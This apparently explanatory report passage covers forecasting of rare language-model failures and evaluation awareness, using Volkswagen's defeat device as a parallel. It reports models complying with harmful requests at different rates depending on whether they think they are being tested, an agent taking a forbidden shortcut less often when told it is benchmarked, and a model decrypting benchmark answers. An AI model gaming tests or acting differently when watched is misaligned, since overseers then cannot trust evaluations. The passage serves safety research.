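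Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. But the researchers made this comparison against 10,000 plain samples per request, and they left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. They also report estimates as low as five in a trillion, which are too low to check with 10,000 samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason before answering.

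The researchers also had another model reword the requests in ways not meant to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst of 25 rewordings. Even a precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the chance of a harmful answer to another wording.

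### A claim of 30 times fewer samples

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often a safe model complies with a harmful request by mixing it with an unsafe model. They combine the raw scores that the two models give to each possible next token, in proportions set by a number α, which is 0 for the unsafe model and 1 for the safe one. They measure the compliance rate at values of α where compliance is common, fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extend the line to α = 1. If the mixture complies 10% of the time at α = 0.4 and 1% of the time at α = 0.6, the line predicts 0.01% for the safe model.

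The factor of 30 is not directly comparable with Angell and colleagues' factor of 10 to 20, because the two teams measured success differently. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row, and scored each method on how well it separated requests the model would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts from requests it would not. A method can score well on this test even if all its estimates are ten times too high, as long as it ranks the requests correctly.

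In Pernice and Aranguri's own test, the new method beat importance sampling. However, their version of importance sampling drew directly from the unsafe model and apparently lacked the blending that Angell and colleagues used, so some of the advantage may be due to a weaker baseline. Pernice and Aranguri also acknowledge that the straight line is only a pattern observed in one pair of models.

### When the forecast is too high, and when it is too low

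In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked out where the errors in Jones and colleagues' forecast come from. Random variation alone usually makes the forecast too high. In a test of 1,000 queries, the method assumes that about one query in 1,000 would exceed the top score. The actual fraction varies from test to test, and its average on a logarithmic scale is nearer one in 1,780. The tenth-highest score is much closer to its assumed position, so the fitted line overestimates how fast risk rises with the number of queries.

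*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, which presents a similar analysis, calls over-prediction the "safety-favorable direction". Schwarzer and Niekum, however, caution against relying on the excess as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of queries and the shape of the tail. If the true tail is heavier than the straight line implies, the forecast tends to be too low.

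The forecast can also be far too low if the test misses a rare kind of query with a high failure rate. Suppose a model is safe on ordinary queries but fails half the time when a request switches between two particular languages, which happens once in a million queries. A test of 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no such request. If the highest elicitation probability among the ordinary queries is 10⁻⁶ and the fitted slope a is −10, a thousandfold increase in queries roughly halves the exponent, so the forecast for a deployment of 10 million queries is about 10⁻³.

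The deployment will contain about ten of the mixed-language requests, each with an elicitation probability of one half, so the forecast is 500 times too low. The ordinary queries could lie perfectly on the line and give no sign of trouble. If q is the share of the rare kind, the chance that m test queries miss it and n deployment queries include it is

(1 − q)^m × [1 − (1 − q)^n],

which here is 99%. Testing 100,000 queries would lower it only to 90%. To have a 95% chance of including even one such request, the test would need about 3 million queries.

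Real prompts can produce errors in the same direction. Schwarzer and Niekum took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and scored them by the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they randomly assigned 250 messages to the test and 2,050 to the deployment. The forecast was almost two orders of magnitude too low, although the deployment was only about eight times the size of the test.

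One proposal is to train models so that their failures become easier to forecast. Training repeatedly divides a set of queries into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. Without safeguards, the training could make a forecast accurate by making the model worse. In one run, the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%, so the main method blocks changes that would directly raise a query's risk.

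### When real queries differ from test queries

These estimates each apply to a particular set of queries. Using them to predict failures after release assumes that real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries but not the kind. Angell and colleagues tested forecasts on unseen queries, but they randomly divided rewordings of the same 309 requests, so the seen and unseen queries were alike.

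In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimate error rates between 0.01% and 0.1% on benchmark questions with a relative standard error of about 1%. That precision does not apply to users who ask different questions. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turn random numbers into strings of tokens and use subset simulation to estimate how often these strings make a model produce extremely long answers, without needing access to the model's weights. Their results varied substantially with how they generated the strings, and they warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

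Users can change a model's failure rate by adapting their queries, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a certain phrasing makes a model fail 30% of the time, and one query in 100 million uses it. A billion queries would produce about three failures. If someone publishes the phrasing and its share rises to one query in 10,000, the same number of queries would produce about 30,000 failures. Schwarzer and Niekum saw a smaller effect when they drew test prompts only from their mildest family of attacks and deployment prompts from the others. The squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

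A product change, such as allowing much longer conversations, can bring in queries that the earlier test did not include. A new tool can also change the elicitation probability of the same query. If a user asks for old emails to be cleared out, a model that only writes text can at worst give bad advice, but one with access to the mailbox can delete the wrong messages.

Comparing the old and new queries statistically may not reveal the danger. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily similar by two standard measures and still have an arbitrarily large gap between their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. In a deployment of a billion queries, replacing one in a million barely changes any overall comparison, but the thousand replacements could be the thousand worst queries.

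### Checking forecasts against real use

OpenAI has compared forecasts of a model's misbehaviour with its actual misbehaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between users and an existing model, removed the model's last answer from each, and had a new model write a replacement. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replacements, and later counted the same kinds in the new model's real conversations. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026.

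OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned the model using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The team improved its forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before looking at the results.

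Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed, giving the closer forecast for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Williams and colleagues also measured how much of the error came from changes in the queries by having GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations and the earlier model's in the same simulated setting. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as the behaviour of tools. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024, gave an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ones.

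The assumption of similar queries therefore worked fairly well for common misbehaviour across a few successive chat models. Williams and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that it would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Their comparison with real use also left out business customers, API use and conversations with attached files. For coding agents, they had another model imitate the tools using records of the tools' past responses, which would not exist for a new tool.

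OpenAI says the method also cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, so these results cannot be used to check the long extrapolation that Jones and colleagues proposed.

After release, a developer could check such a forecast by counting failures. A predicted rate of one in 10 million implies about 100 failures in a billion conversations, and a count far outside 80 to 120 would be strong evidence against the forecast. But the program that detects failures has to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100,000, it will raise 10,000 false alarms, and only about 1% of its flags will be real failures.

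Developers can use elicitation probabilities to check a forecast before a serious failure occurs. A developer could release a model to a small group, forecast the highest elicitation probability among the group's next million queries, and then measure it. If the forecast was one in 1,000 and some query has a probability of one in ten, the extrapolation is wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest this kind of continuous monitoring and note that testers can save effort by sampling fewer answers to queries unlikely to be among the worst. The developer would have to repeat the check whenever the users, the product or the tools changed.

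## Systems that behave differently when tested, 2015 to 2026

Methods from proof loading to the forecasting of rare failures all depend on a system behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested. A girder sags by the same amount under an inspector's locomotive as under a passenger train of the same weight. Some tests changed the object, as the overpressure test changed the Comet fuselage, but they did so through physical stress that engineers could analyse afterwards. If a system can distinguish a test from real use and act on the difference, even a long record of successful tests may be weak evidence of how it will behave in service.

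### Volkswagen's defeat device

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The allegations covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015).

Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a published schedule of speeds. The fixed schedule made results repeatable, but it also made the test easy to recognise, because the speeds and duration were known in advance and the steering wheel hardly moved. The EPA's notice listed steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure among the software's inputs.

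When these inputs matched the test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, at up to 40 times the standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The standard was 0.07 grams a mile, so the worst cars emitted about 2.8 grams a mile.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the problem in 2014 by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta's emissions were 15 to 35 times the standard and a Passat's were 5 to 20 times, although both cars had met it in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the standard on the road too, so neither the instruments nor the roads could explain the Volkswagen results.

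Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them. California's engineers then repeated one phase of the laboratory test several times, and emissions rose as the run continued. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen, pressed for an explanation, admitted in September 2015 that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests.

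The European Union was already preparing a road test when the scandal broke. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass both the laboratory test and a road test that measured emissions with portable instruments. From September 2019, the rule covered all new cars. On the road, diesel cars could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, a tolerance that regulators later reduced. The road test covers only a limited range of conditions, such as temperature and altitude, so a car could still pass it and pollute heavily on a very cold day.

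A short calculation shows what such a system does to test results. Suppose it treats a share r of tests as tests, and mistakes a share f of real uses for tests. Let p_T be its failure rate when it treats a situation as a test, and p_U its failure rate when it treats the situation as real use. Testers see a failure rate of r·p_T + (1 − r)·p_U, and users experience f·p_T + (1 − f)·p_U. The tests therefore understate the failure rate in use by

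(r − f)(p_U − p_T).

For Volkswagen, r was close to 1 and f close to 0, so laboratory tests missed almost the whole difference. More laboratory tests would not have helped, because the 3/n bound applies only to the failure rate in the laboratory. The gap disappears if the system cannot tell tests from real use (r = f), or if it behaves the same way in both (p_U = p_T). Researchers therefore have to measure recognition and changes in behaviour separately.

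### Three ways to measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell a test from real use. The term describes what researchers can detect in a model's output or internal activity, and does not imply consciousness.

The simplest way to measure whether a model can recognize a test is to ask it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. On this scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored about 0.92.

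*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest, so models released since may well score higher.

These scores depend on the method. A set of questions that worked well for one model lowered another's score by up to 0.08, so the researchers chose questions for each model separately. Which model wrote a real-use transcript also explained 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript appeared. Asking a model directly gives roughly an upper limit on its awareness in ordinary use, because a model that can answer the question may never raise it unprompted. This holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has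 checked.

Researchers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and count remarks such as "this may be a test". The results vary greatly with the model and the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) collected 3,000 answers to honesty-test questions from each of six open models, and found signs of awareness in 0.2% to 6% of the answers. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found rates of 13% to 52% on tests consisting of harmful requests.

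A model can also recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to do this. It picked up cues in the prompt about as well as the original model but seldom mentioned them in its reasoning.

The third method uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, rather than its words. Researchers record these activations and train a simple classifier on them to separate tests from real use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.3-70B in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Their best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83 on a set of questions about whether a prompt came from testing or deployment. They then applied a similar classifier to four sets of prompts used to test for deception. It labelled 37% of the prompts in one set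 as tests, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues found in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that the internal signal separating tests from real use grew steadily with model size across 15 models.

Such a classifier may detect a prompt's format instead of its purpose, since many tests are multiple-choice questions and few real users write that way. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, rewrote real users' requests in benchmark format, and a standard classifier labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Training on examples that separated format from purpose reduced this error to 7.2%. But that figure comes from new prompts in the same collections as the training examples, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the collections. The retrained classifier labelled none of the prompts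 in two other collections as tests, although both consisted of prompts for safety tests.

The methods also give conflicting results. Heidari and colleagues compared the internal signal with the written reasoning for each prompt, and the correlation never exceeded 0.19. In most of the models, this was no better than the correlation for a random direction in the activations. A low rate of stated awareness is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot recognise a test.

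### Whether recognition changes behaviour

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) edited the weights of three open models so that the models reasoned about tests more or less often. They gave each model 150 harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript, in two versions. One version named a real institution, such as Stanford University, and the other named an invented one, such as "Test University". The table shows how often the models carried out the tasks that named real institutions.

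| Model | Unedited | Edited to be more aware | Edited to be less aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

QwQ and the DeepSeek model complied with harmful requests more often when the edit made them more aware of being tested, so a test that they recognised would overstate the danger. Qwen3 complied twice as often when the edit made it less aware, so a test that it recognised would understate the danger, just as the laboratory test understated emissions from Volkswagen's cars. The unedited models all complied more often, by 9 to 34 percentage points, when the institution was fictional.

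A model might treat either a hypothetical request or a graded one as a test, but the hypothetical request seems harmless, while the graded one seems to call for good behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different statements added. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points but hardly changed the average. Saying that a grader would assess the answer lowered average compliance from 18% to about 13%, and saying that the situation was real lowered it to about 12%.

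Nayan and colleagues' measures of awareness were mostly unrelated to one another. Only one of 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. Models that were better at recognising tests tended to be less resistant to changes of framing, a strong negative correlation (−0.79).

The strongest sign that a current model behaves differently when tested comes from a small experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same statement lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

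Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, released alongside Fable 5.2, found similar evidence. According to cheema, reviewers with access to the model's internal activity judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The figure does not show whether this awareness made the choices better or worse.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort tests of ability as well as tests of safety. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search test it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. A high score obtained this way is weak evidence of how well the model finds obscure facts.

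*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how agents handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. Unexpectedly, all six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure substantially improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. A model's idea of what the testers want may therefore affect its behaviour more than whether it recognises a test.

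### Proposed remedies and their weaknesses

Testers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. OpenAI's simulated deployments replace the last answer in a real conversation. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, takes tasks from real use and runs them in a test environment. This helps show whether the task or the environment reveals that it is a test.

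Neither approach removes every clue. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of real conversations, the identity of the original model still explained 8% to 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations looked. Real conversations also seldom contain the situations that worry testers most, such as an agent with a chance to disable its own monitoring. Testers have to invent those, and Nguyen and colleagues' classifier easily recognised the invented deception tests.

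Developers could instead limit what models learn about tests. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes removing descriptions of specific tests, training environments and oversight methods from the training text of potentially dangerous models. Cam is confident that this would help somewhat, but supports the claim mainly with argument, and experiments are still under way.

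Filtering could stop a model from recognising a particular published test, but the model could still infer that it is being tested from other signs, such as a company email system that contains only six messages. An agent with web access could also look up what the filter had removed. Later training can increase awareness by itself. Feng and colleagues examined successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 and found that stated awareness rose substantially after reinforcement learning, the stage that rewarded the model for correct answers. Filtering would also make a model less useful to safety researchers, because the model would know little about safety testing.

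Testers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its internal signal of being tested. Feng and colleagues identified 5,000 neurons that were unusually active or inactive when a model wrote about being tested, and fixed each at its ordinary average. Stated awareness of being tested fell to 1.4% or less in every model and test they tried, and the internal signal weakened too.

But the change also made QwQ-32B refuse fewer harmful requests, even in answers that would not have mentioned a test. The same neurons also contributed directly to refusal, and when the researchers preserved that contribution, about half of the lost refusals returned. A tester who took the first result as the model's behaviour in real use would have overestimated how dangerous it was. Abdelnabi and Salem's edit had made the same model comply less when it was less aware of being tested, though on different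 tasks. Until researchers can explain such opposite results, suppression is more useful for finding models that need further study than for predicting failure rates.

Monitoring after release is the closest equivalent to putting instruments in a car on the road. It measures behaviour in real use, and if reviewers work from ordinary records, they add nothing to the conversation that a model could detect. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between its safety tests and production. The comparison is only as good as the match between the two, because models would also do better in production if the warnings there were clearer than in the tests. Monitoring also finds failures only after users have encountered them, and it is slow to find rare ones.

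### Wrong guesses and accidental shifts

Sceptics can point out that models often misclassify real use as a test. An AUROC of 0.89 would let Claude Opus 4.6 identify at best about 81% of tests while mislabelling 19% of real conversations, if its scores for the two followed bell curves of equal width. By the formula above, tests would hide about 61% of any difference in its behaviour, compared with almost all of it for Volkswagen. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, more than 99% of the conversations the model labelled as tests would be real.

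When a model mistakes real use for a test, its behavior in the two becomes more alike, but the mistake can itself cause harm. An agent that treats a real company's records as part of an exercise may delete them. QwQ complied more with harmful requests when it was more aware of being tested, so for a model like it, each such mistake would make real use more dangerous.

The effect on behaviour may also be small. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who added or removed statements of awareness in open models' reasoning and found at most small effects on the answers. However, it also cites Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that a similar change altered how often models acted covertly. Feng and colleagues' work supports a small effect, since the written statements themselves accounted for only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals.

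A shift in behaviour need not be deliberate either. A forged transcript from "Test University" would deceive almost no one, so a model that produces one more readily than a forged Stanford transcript may be responding sensibly to the lower risk. Models also learn from text in which people answer exercises and real requests differently, and they could reproduce that difference without aiming to pass a test.

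The cause matters a great deal for the remedy, though hardly at all for estimating a failure rate, since the estimate is wrong by the same amount either way. If a model is merely sensitive to artificial names or benchmark formats, testers can vary those details and measure the effect. A model that was trying to pass would look for whatever clues remained, so removing the known ones would give much less assurance. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested. The decision was reasonable, since the evaluator could not tell which kind of sensitivity it was seeing.

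### How far the Volkswagen comparison holds

Volkswagen employees wrote a software rule to detect emissions tests. The rule was nearly always right, and it consistently lowered emissions during tests. The company knew the rule's purpose, so regulators could demand an explanation. Engineers could find the rule in the software and remove it. No developer is known to have written such a rule into a commercial language model. When language models behave differently under test, the difference arises in training. It varies between models and can make their behaviour look better or worse in tests than in real use, and developers cannot rely on a model's own explanation of it.

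The methods of detection are more comparable. California's engineers repeated part of a laboratory schedule, and the car's emissions rose, though repetition should not have affected a clean car. When peralice added one line to a prompt, the rate of forbidden shortcuts fell by four fifths, though the line should not have affected an honest agent. Testers can compare behaviour before and after such changes without knowing how a system recognises a test, or whether anyone intended it to.
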